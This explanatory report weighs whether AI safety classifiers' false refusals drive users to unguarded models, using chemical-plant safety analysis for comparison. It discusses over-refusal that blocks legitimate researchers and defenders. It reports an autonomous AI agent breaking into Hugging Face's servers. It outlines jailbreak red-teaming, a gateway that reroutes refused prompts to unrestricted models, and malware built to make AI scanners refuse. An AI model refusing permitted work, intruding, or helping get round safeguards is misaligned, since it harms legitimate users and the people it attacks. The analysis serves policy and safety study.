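# Do false refusals that drive users to unguarded AI models cancel the risk reduction credited to safety classifiers?

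## How a safety classifier is credited with reducing risk

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that checks users' requests or the model's answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Developers of the most capable models run classifiers because much expert knowledge can be used for harm as well as good. A model that can help a biologist design a drug might help someone else design a pathogen, and a model that finds software flaws is useful to attackers as well as to the people who repair the flaws. When a developer assesses whether it can release such a model, it expects less harm with a classifier in place because fewer dangerous requests get an answer. The classifier's risk credit is the factor by which the assessment lowers the expected frequency of harm for this reason.

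Classifiers also block people who mean no harm. A blocked toxicologist or network administrator may take the request to another model with looser filters or none, and so may an attacker. People disagree about how much of the credited risk reduction remains once users can switch models. Process engineers have had a published method for crediting safeguards since 2001, and it is the clearest starting point for this question.

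### Layer of protection analysis

The engineers' method is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Chemical companies worked it out during the 1990s, and AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes it as a simplified quantitative tool that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. An analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and identifies its initiating event, meaning the failure or error that starts the sequence, and estimates how often that event happens in a year. Then the analyst lists the independent protection layers. These are devices, systems or actions that can each stop the accident alone, whatever started it and whatever the other layers do. Each layer gets a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. The rest is multiplication:

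accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

A diagram from Purdue University shows this as a simplified event tree. The sequence either stops or continues at each layer, and the accident happens only on the branch where every layer fails. If the resulting frequency is higher than the company tolerates, the plant needs another layer. The calculation can also be done in reverse. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains that the gap between the estimated frequency and the target gives the risk reduction still required, which translates into a PFD for the new safety system.

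In an example with illustrative numbers, a reactor's cooling fails about once in ten years, causing pressure to build up. An automatic shutdown fails one time in ten, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.1. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 backs up the shutdown. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives that value as achievable for a single valve. The vessel then ruptures 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The relief valve is credited with reducing the risk a hundredfold.

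Bridges and Dowell, who originated the method, spend much of their paper complaining that plants claim credit too easily. A layer earns no credit unless the plant maintains it well enough. The PFD must also cover everything that could stop the layer from working, including any bypass operators might leave on. Several companies found that their relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, but that the chance that someone had left a shut-off valve closed in the same pipe was about 0.01 to 0.04. The committee behind the industry's guidelines therefore set the PFD of such an arrangement at 0.1 until the site proves its error rate is low or installs something more reliable. In the example above, that raises the estimated rupture frequency from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000, even though the relief valve itself is unchanged.

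### The same sum for misuse

In theory, the method applies fairly easily to AI misuse. The initiating event is a malicious user sending a dangerous request. The PFD is the classifier's miss rate, the share of dangerous requests it lets through. Suppose 100 such requests arrive in a year and the classifier catches 95 of them. The other five get an answer, so the miss rate is 0.05 and the classifier is credited with reducing risk twentyfold. If the developer also reviews accounts for suspicious patterns, and this stops half of the requests the classifier missed, the combined credit is fortyfold.

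That last step assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which looks doubtful here. A weapons question disguised as vaccine research might well get past the classifier and the reviewer for the same reason. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within the law, notes that multiplying the probabilities is valid only where safeguards fail independently, and that correlated failures make the risk reduction smaller. Bridges and colleagues are stricter, saying that an analyst cannot use LOPA without independence and must use more detailed methods.

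A safety classifier also differs from a relief valve because people try to defeat it. Attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and when one stops working they look for another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), testers attacked two of Anthropic's classifier systems with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries. Four of the jailbreaks worked on all eight test questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. In a newer design, testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the only jailbreak that worked on every question took 100 hours. These figures measure effort and don't convert neatly into a probability of failure on demand (PFD). If a classifier misses 5% of attempts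 by casual attackers, a developer can infer little from that about how it would perform against someone prepared to spend 100 hours.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build the effort into the accounts. Their hypothetical developer makes three estimates:

- the risk that would exist if nobody deployed the AI assistant;
- the risk if the developer deployed it without safeguards;
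- the risk with safeguards, given how long testers needed to evade them and how much time novice attackers would be willing to spend.

The reduction credited to the safeguards is the risk without them minus the risk with them. The developer checks whether the remaining risk, beyond what would exist without the assistant, is within its limit.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates baseline harm from the harm that AI adds, and applies this approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For biology, it finds the evidence too limited to support a quantitative floor. Any figure for the risk reduction credited to a biology classifier, including the twentyfold one above, is therefore only illustrative.

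### The threshold and its two errors

A classifier scores each exchange and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. It can make two kinds of error: missing a dangerous request, or blocking a legitimate one, which is a false refusal. Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangerous requests but increases false refusals, so reducing both takes a better classifier.

A developer can start by deciding how many exchanges it is willing to block. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several systems so that each would block 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how hard the systems were to break. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

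A false refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for any one ordinary user, but most blocked requests can still be legitimate when attackers are rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and blocks 0.05% of the rest. That gives 95 correct blocks and about 5,000 false refusals, so roughly 98 of every 100 blocked requests are legitimate. This happens because there are so many more harmless requests than malicious ones. With ten times as many malicious requests, about 84% of the blocked ones would still be legitimate.

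One persistent user can make many requests, so these proportions among blocked requests may not match those among blocked users. A developer also cannot simply count the malicious requests in its traffic, because the classifier does not flag the ones it misses. But unless malicious requests are much more common than in the example, most blocked users had a legitimate reason to ask.

### A strict threshold in practice

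Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small group of vetted partners, but the two differ in their safeguards. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that the company would block answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that in most cases a less powerful model would answer instead. Anthropic conceded at the launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

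Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a "safety margin", which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin is meant to catch dangerous requests that look almost innocent. It also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly gets past the classifier unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway.

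In biology, Anthropic went further and launched the model with almost all queries blocked. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that dangerous and beneficial work can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Skilled attackers can exploit this similarity by presenting a weapons task as ordinary research. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It therefore accepted a high number of false refusals, many of which it removed in a revision that August.

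According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a block. That figure includes the many users who never ask about biology or security. For a working biologist, the block rate must have been close to 100%. Even after the revisions, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the blocks intentionally broad and advises against using the model for professional biology research.

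Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models covers the risks from novel chemical and biological weapons. In it, the company judges that the new classifiers, together with a vetted-access programme, "significantly reduce the risks" compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It gives no numerical estimate of the reduction.

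### Displacement and the two credits

The *System Card* compares the same model with and without its safeguards, but does not address what a blocked user does next. That user still has the same question and can take it to another model. Some models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's monitoring or filters. Others run on a company's servers but answer requests that a stricter provider would block. This report calls both kinds unguarded models, and uses "displacement" to mean the movement of blocked users to them or to some other method.

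If a blocked attacker finds equally good help from another model, the classifier protects its developer's model but leaves the overall risk about the same. If the other model is much worse, most of the credited risk reduction remains. Legitimate users who leave after false refusals do not attack anyone, so their leaving can affect risk only indirectly.

The answer may depend on whether the credit is for having a classifier or for making it stricter, since these are separate decisions. The moderate threshold in the table comes from the earlier example. The strict threshold is a second illustration, in which the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and blocks 0.5% of other requests.

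| Per 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious | No classifier | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 0 | 95 | 99 |
| Malicious requests answered | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| False refusals | 0 | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| Risk credit | none | 20-fold | 100-fold |

Installing the classifier stops 95 malicious requests, with about 53 false refusals for each one stopped. Tightening it stops four more, with about 11,250 false refusals for each. The tightening still looks impressive under LOPA because it multiplies the credit by five, and stopping those four requests may justify the extra refusals where a single success could kill thousands of people. But the extra credit depends on very few attackers, and the tightening turns away very many legitimate users, so displacement could cancel the extra credit while leaving most of the credit for having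 a classifier intact.

Anthropic tightened its safeguards in this way within weeks of the launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but, by the company's own account, also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company's tests had also shown that several less capable models, some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities. The stricter setting could therefore remove little risk from that particular behaviour, although the wider margin may still have made more serious jailbreaks harder to achieve.

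## Why plant operators bypass safety systems that trip without cause

The automatic safety systems in a chemical plant make the same two kinds of error as a classifier. They can fail to act when the pressure in a vessel is too high, or shut the process down when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. Layer of protection analysis counts only the failures to act. A spurious trip costs money but leaves the plant in a safe state. However, operators who have to deal with many spurious trips may switch the safety system off, which leaves the plant without that protection when the pressure really is too high.

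### What causes spurious trips and what they cost

A typical safety function has a sensor that measures a quantity such as pressure, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve or switch that acts when the reading is too high. A fault in any of these parts can trigger the whole function, partly by design. Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016), in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, explain that most such systems shut the process down if certain parts fail or the power goes off. This avoids running the plant without a working safety system, but it makes needless interruptions more likely.

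Some trips happen when nothing is broken. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight and another that reacts to a welder's flame, which is real but not an emergency. They call these false demands.

A spurious trip stops production, and Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, lists two ways it can also reduce safety. People have to investigate and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. They also lose trust in the safety function and may bypass it, meaning that they disable it while the plant keeps running. Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), in *Functional Safety*, note that industrial accidents happen more often during start-up and shutdown than in steady operation, as aircraft accidents do during take-off and landing. Engineers classify a spurious trip as a safe failure,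 but it forces the plant into one of these more dangerous phases.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, covers both failures to act and trips without cause. Clause 10.3.2 requires the plant to specify a maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each safety function, alongside the target for how reliably the function must act. The plant chooses the limit, and the standard gives no formula for calculating the rate. According to Ye, engineers often ignore the requirement because they are preoccupied with the probability of failure on demand.

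### From nuisance to bypass

Vaudrey and de Salis argue that adding safety functions to a plant reduces risk only up to a point, after which risk rises again. One reason is that more functions cause more interruptions. When a function becomes enough of a nuisance, someone bypasses it, sometimes without the formal review that should come first. Their typical example is the explosion suppressor, a device meant to smother an explosion as it starts, which sites disable because it keeps going off for no reason. They give no figure for how often this happens.

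Bypassing a safety system can look sensible to the person doing it. In *A Practical Approach to Preventing Systematic Error*, Roche and Summers (2019) describe people weighing the costs and benefits of following a procedure. Skipping it is certain to save time today, while an accident seems unlikely and far off. Roche and Summers add that people who break the rules rarely mean harm and often think they are helping to get the job done. Harsher penalties seldom change the decision, because everyone already knows that the consequences of a major accident are severe.

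Real emergencies are rare, so usually nothing happens after a bypass. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* warns that this can give staff a false sense of security. A bypass meant to last an hour can then stay on for months. According to Bridges and Thomas (2012) in *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification Calculations*, a plant can lose its protection when someone bypasses a function because of a spurious trip and never removes the bypass. They don't expect reminder alarms to help much, since staff will acknowledge the alarm and leave the bypass on.

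### What a bypass does to the credit

The effect on the credited risk reduction is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of demands, meaning occasions when the plant needs the safety function, that arrive while it is bypassed. The function fails on all of those. On the rest, it fails with its ordinary PFD:

effective PFD = (1 − b) × PFD + b

A safety function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 reduces risk a hundredfold. If 5% of demands arrive while the function is bypassed, its effective PFD is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595, and the risk reduction falls to about seventeenfold.

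Bridges and Thomas make a similar correction by adding the probability of human error to the PFD, which gives nearly the same answer when both numbers are small. In one of their examples, a function that stops a compressor motor has a PFD of 0.008, counting only equipment failures. Adding human errors raises it to 0.063, which cuts the credit from 125-fold to about 16-fold. Most of the increase comes from two bypasses that staff might leave on, each with a probability of 0.02. The 0.02 is a general error rate, about average for the sites that Bridges's consultancy had visited. It covers bypasses left on for any reason, so it is not an estimate of how many bypasses spurious trips cause.

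The formula also caps the credit. With b at 0.05, even a function that never failed would reduce risk only twentyfold. Improving the PFD tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, without changing b would raise the credit only from about 17-fold to just under 20-fold.

Making a safety function stricter can reduce the protection it provides. Suppose the PFD is 0.01 and 1% of demands arrive during a bypass, so the real credit is about fiftyfold. The plant then makes the function more sensitive, which lowers the PFD to 0.001 and raises the claimed credit to a thousandfold, but causes more spurious trips. If operators respond by bypassing it more often and b rises to 2%, the real credit drops slightly, to about 48-fold. If b rises to 5%, the real credit drops to about twentyfold.

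An analyst can't calculate b, the share of emergencies that occur while a function is in bypass, from bypass hours alone, because emergencies don't occur at a constant rate. If a function is in bypass 1% of the time, but those hours are start-ups with five times the usual rate of emergencies, b is nearly 5%.

### Accidents after a bypass

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, a technician employed by the rig's owner, Transocean, told federal investigators that managers had "inhibited" the general alarm because they did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning, Claims Journal (2010) reported. According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), Williams said the system still monitored for fire and gas, but its sound and light alarms were disabled. He thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before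 the explosion. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says* reported his testimony that the alarm had been disabled for a year.

Transocean disputed this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that the company released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an inspection report from that April. The inspectors had found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced. That fits Williams's account, since he said the sirens and lights were off, not the detectors. The crew's statements are harder to reconcile with his account. Even if Williams was right, a working alarm would have done less than an automatic shutdown, because it would only have given people time to get away or react.

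In other accidents, people had disabled the protection for reasons other than false trips. Two workers died in an explosion at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, in 2008. Bridges and Thomas explain that staff had bypassed a safety function to make a start-up go more smoothly, and that the reactant then went into the vessel without solvent. The explosion happened about 80 feet from a store of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical.

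AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2019) describes a 1999 explosion at an alumina plant that injured 29 people. The plant processed a slurry that solidified if it stopped moving, so staff routinely disabled safeguards to keep it flowing. They had bypassed the high-pressure shutdown, which let them run the slurry above the design pressure. They had also disabled relief valves that leaked after opening. The leaks were a nuisance, but staff disabled the safeguards mainly to maintain production.

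In December 2005, a tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and the resulting explosion injured 43 people. Roche and Summers explain that the tank's level gauge had stuck, as it had 14 times in the previous three and a half months. An independent switch should have stopped the filling. No one had deliberately bypassed it, but maintenance staff had failed to refit a lock it needed to work.

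These accidents show how much harm can follow when a safeguard is not working, but they are much weaker evidence that false trips are the usual reason. False alarms were the stated motive only on Deepwater Horizon, where the company disputed the facts. Vaudrey and de Salis, Ye, and Bridges and Thomas all treat the link between false trips and bypasses as familiar from practice, but none of them measures it.

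### What the German surveys found

The best numbers on how often people disable safeguards come from factory machines. These safeguards are mostly guards, such as fences and doors that stop the machine when opened, and devices such as light barriers. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by Germany's statutory accident insurance body, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily, for certain tasks, on 17.2%. The combined estimate was 39.6% for wood and metal companies and 22.4% for the chemical industry.

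These are estimates by people who chose to answer a questionnaire, which DGUV distributed at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media, rather than counts from inspections. They are also unsuitable as values of b. They cover a chemical company's machine guards, not the systems that stop its reactors from exploding, and they measure the share of machines with defeated guards, not the share of demands that arrive during a bypass.

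The survey does show that managers' attitudes matter. Where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had them, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rate was also about twice as high (36.8% against 17.9%). These companies may well be careless in other ways, so the safeguards probably don't explain the whole difference. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the same survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards. The survey asked only whether an accident had ever happened, so that number must depend on a further estimate.

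An earlier German study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), asked why people bypass safeguards. It collected 940 questionnaires, mostly from safety inspectors and specialists. Respondents estimated that nearly 37% of safeguards on metalworking machines were permanently or temporarily defeated. About 43% of the reasons they gave were about time (working faster, pressure to perform or raising output). In Apfeld's later account of the study, *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, faster work is the most common reason, with 353 mentions, followed by convenience with 238. Poor ergonomics has 177. False trips do not appear as a category.

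The surveys show that safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, but they can't be used to estimate how many people disable a safeguard because it trips without cause. The newer survey found that people defeat safeguards most often while clearing faults, setting up machines and making repairs, which may all require watching a moving part closely. Apfeld reports that most of the machines with defeated safeguards had no safe mode for this kind of work. Some could not be fully operated without disabling the guard. A door switch that stops the machine in this situation is working correctly, but it still keeps the worker from doing the job.

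### How voting reduces spurious trips

Plants can reduce spurious trips without giving up much protection by using several sensors. They usually use two-out-of-three voting, in which the system trips when at least two of three sensors report danger. Lundteigen and Rausand note that this arrangement tolerates one fault of each kind, so a single sensor can neither shut down the plant with a false high reading nor prevent a shutdown by failing to respond.

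The table compares four arrangements using Ye's formulas. The inputs are illustrative. Each sensor causes a false trip once in ten years and misses 1% of real demands, repairs take three days, and 5% of failures affect all the sensors together.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips | Chance of missing a real demand |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | once in 10 years | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either one can trip the plant | once in 5 years | 0.0006 |
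| Two sensors, both must agree | once in about 190 years | 0.02 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | once in about 180 years | 0.0009 |

With two sensors, designers have to choose which error to reduce. If either sensor can trip the plant, the system misses far fewer emergencies than with one sensor but has twice as many false trips. If both sensors must detect a problem before the plant trips, false trips almost disappear but the system misses twice as many emergencies. Adding a third sensor achieves most of the reduction in both errors, because it provides more information instead of just moving the limit.

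Voting is less effective against false demands, because all three detectors may mistake a welder's flame for a fire. It also doesn't prevent people from disabling the whole function. The compressor example from Bridges and Thomas had two-out-of-three voting, but its PFD still rose to 0.063 once they included human error.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

A false refusal is more like the welder's flame than a broken sensor, because a classifier that blocks a toxicologist's question for looking like an attacker's has not malfunctioned. The German findings also fit fairly well, since the toxicologist, like the worker setting up a machine, has a legitimate task that a safeguard is blocking. Some users in this position will probably look for a way around it.

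The comparison with plant bypasses becomes much weaker once a user leaves for another AI model. According to AIChE, an improper bypass can result in the hazard that the safeguard was there to prevent. Bypassing the safeguard does not change the reactor or its pressure. When a user leaves a guarded model, its classifier keeps checking everyone else's requests. The plant formula counts every bypassed demand as a complete loss of protection, so it would overstate the loss when the user moves to a less capable model. A matching formula for AI users has to include the new model's capability.

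It also matters which users leave. If a plant operator disables an annoying shutdown system and a cooling pump fails months later, everyone nearby is in danger, even though the operator had nothing to do with the pump failure. With AI misuse, the danger comes from the user, so a legitimate user who leaves creates no attack. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, all the users behind the 5,000 false refusals could leave and the guarded model would still answer only five malicious requests.

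Attackers may leave too, but they do so because the classifier correctly blocks their dangerous requests, and they would have the same reason to leave if it never blocked a harmless one. Reducing false refusals might therefore keep many legitimate users without changing how many attackers look elsewhere. A plant has no real equivalent to attackers leaving, because shutting down an overheating reactor doesn't move the heat to another reactor with weaker protection.

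The engineering comparison works better when one person's decision also removes the safeguard for other people. Suppose a developer lets business customers switch off the filters on their accounts, and a company does so because false refusals keep interrupting its programmers. Everyone with access to the account, including a malicious employee or an intruder with a stolen password, can then use the same model without the filters. DGUV similarly says that permanently defeated guards also endanger people who don't know they are disabled.

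The plant formula applies directly here, with b as the share of malicious requests that come through unfiltered accounts. The strict threshold in the earlier table had a miss rate of 0.01, or a hundredfold credit. If 5% of malicious requests came through unfiltered accounts, that credit would fall to about seventeenfold, less than the moderate threshold's twentyfold credit, provided customers left the moderate filter on. Whether 5% is close to realistic depends on how many attackers have access to such accounts, which the plant evidence doesn't show.

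A whole organisation that moves its work to an unguarded model partly resembles a plant that bypasses a safety system. Its managers may move because of false refusals, but a classifier then no longer screens dangerous requests from any employee or intruder who wants to misuse the model, even though false refusals had nothing to do with that person's motive. As with an individual who leaves, the added risk depends on what the new model can do.

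A developer that lets customers switch filters off still runs the model, so it can count the unfiltered accounts, monitor them for misuse and turn the filters back on. It can do none of this if an organisation moves to an open-weight model on its own computers.

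## The view that displacement cancels the credit

Some people in security and technology policy conclude that strict classifiers on hosted models remove very little risk, because attackers can switch to open-weight models just as companies can. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the policy institute CEPA, argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage.

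The argument has four steps:

1. Capable unguarded models are available to anyone, including attackers.
2. When a classifier blocks an attacker, it therefore only sends the attacker to one of those models.
3. Defenders and researchers mostly keep to the rules of the hosted services, so most of the refusals fall on them.
4. A stricter classifier therefore removes little risk, and may add some by slowing down the people who stop attacks.

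*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by WWT, a technology company that sells security services, gives the fullest version of this view. WWT argues that attackers use jailbroken or open-weight models, so a hosted model's safeguards never screen their requests. It writes, "The people who follow the rules are the only ones the rules can reach." Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research group, adds that attackers don't even need jailbreaks: "They can just pick a model that doesn't refuse them."

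Good evidence supports the claim that unguarded models are available. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point thinks the guardrails on all open-weight models can probably be removed. Some of these models also perform nearly as well as the best hosted models on particular tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes a test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos.

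### The marginal-risk argument

This view relies on a comparison that researchers had already worked out in the debate over whether developers should release open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that people should judge such a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. For example, an open-weight model that gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic adds little risk if anyone can already find the same information online.

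Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies who would misuse the model and how, then works out how much of that misuse would happen anyway and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the model adds, considers how easily new defences could deal with that risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

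They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models in early 2024 to be low for AI that searches software for vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools for this and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone malicious had succeeded with an open model. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models made it much easier for people without expertise to produce such images, and many image models could run on a phone or laptop.

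Kapoor and colleagues ask how much harm an open model adds when closed models already exist. In making the displacement argument, WWT and Talos in effect reverse this comparison and ask how much harm a block prevents when open models are already available. For the sexual images, a block probably prevents very little. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to keep misusing the models already released even if future ones have robust safeguards, and a filter on a hosted image generator does not affect the copies on people's laptops.

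The answer could be quite different for cyberattacks or pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence for each kind of misuse. People who say that a block prevents nothing should meet the same standard, though few can yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

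One part of the 2024 analysis does support the displacement view. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from vulnerability searches as low partly because they assumed defenders would keep having better access to the best tools. Strict classifiers weaken that assumption when they block defenders from those tools.

Marginal risk can also be small at every step while the total keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends fixing a limit on tolerable risk before making any comparison. The same thing could happen with classifiers. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with equally strict classifiers, and one company removes its classifier. Each of the other four could then correctly say that its own classifier prevents little, because attackers can use the fifth model. But if all four removed their classifiers, attackers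 would have five unguarded models, and closing the gap would require five companies to act instead of one.

OpenAI has written a version of this reasoning into its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The company says it might adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

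### The Hugging Face case

People who hold this view most often cite an incident from July 2026. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, found that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent system, software that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of the company's servers over a weekend.

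Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The security team first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face does not name the providers or say whether a separate classifier or the model itself refused.

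The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later technical account that records about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to that account, open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, deciphered most of the code that the intruder had split up and encrypted. Because the model ran in-house, no stolen credentials left the company during the analysis.

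Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an attack. But it also wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

Others drew broader conclusions from the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that attackers ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cites the incident as proof that open models make cyber defence easier, although he agrees that models should refuse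 some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who says that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage".

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't support Talos's claim that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Hugging Face reported no delay, and said that AI analysis let its team do in hours what would usually take days. The failed attempts with hosted models must have taken some time, but the company doesn't say how much. Talos is more convincing when it points out that Hugging Face works with open-weight models for a living, and that most organisations could not have switched so easily during an attack.

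### What refusals cost defenders and researchers

Talos calls the harm such refusals do to defenders a "safety penalty". When a model won't explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand, and attackers gain time. Talos thinks this penalty was acceptable when hosted models were far better than open-weight ones. It now believes open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders get little in return for putting up with the refusals.

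Some analysts are already trying the alternatives. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* quotes a malware analyst at Open Analysis Labs who tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and said it made his team wonder why they were paying Anthropic. Talos also suggests that companies install a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused prompts to an unrestricted model. With such a gateway, false refusals would lead to displacement without any user deciding to leave.

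A vaccine researcher has described a similar experience in biology. Nigeria's government had called for work on a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had recently resurged there. The researcher wanted to use the virus's genetic data to choose fragments that might trigger an immune response, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and restricted their answers. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the researcher is now preparing to test the fragments in the laboratory. The researcher supports biological safeguards but asks whether they reduce the risk if a user can take the question to another model. People who study diseases common in poorer countries may face these refusals more often than other researchers.

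These costs are real, but if unguarded models are good enough that a blocked attacker loses nothing, a blocked defender can use them too and loses little. Hugging Face did this when hosted models refused its requests. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that if the United States had banned Chinese models, the company would have had only the hosted models that refused. Displacement therefore limited the damage from the false refusals in this case.

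Talos could answer that switching is harder for defenders, since buying the hardware can take months and few security teams have the skills to run a large model. Defenders also have less time during an attack than attackers have while preparing one. These differences would explain how a refusal can hurt defenders more even when both groups have the same alternatives. But attackers also need hardware and skills, and Talos itself lists services that rent out open-weight models without adding refusals of their own.

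Attackers can also exploit a strict classifier directly. WWT describes malware that contains passages about chemical or nuclear weapons, included only to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file. It cites a test by Cloudflare's security team in which detection accuracy fell as low as 12%. The test combined messages aimed at the AI with malicious code buried in very large files, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from refusals. Still, a stricter threshold could help attackers in this way even if they never use the guarded model themselves.

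A stricter threshold increases overall risk if the extra false refusals do more harm than the extra blocks prevent. In the earlier example, tightening the classifier added about 11,250 false refusals for each extra malicious request it stopped. If the blocked attackers had nowhere else to go, the tightening would increase risk only if the average false refusal did more than 1/11,250 of the harm of an answered malicious request. If nine-tenths of the blocked harm reappeared elsewhere, that figure would fall to 1/112,500. Most false refusals probably do no harm of this kind, because the user is debugging ordinary code or can rephrase the question, but a few during a serious attack could do a lot. No one who makes the displacement argument estimates the average harm.

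### Whether a blocked attacker gets equal help

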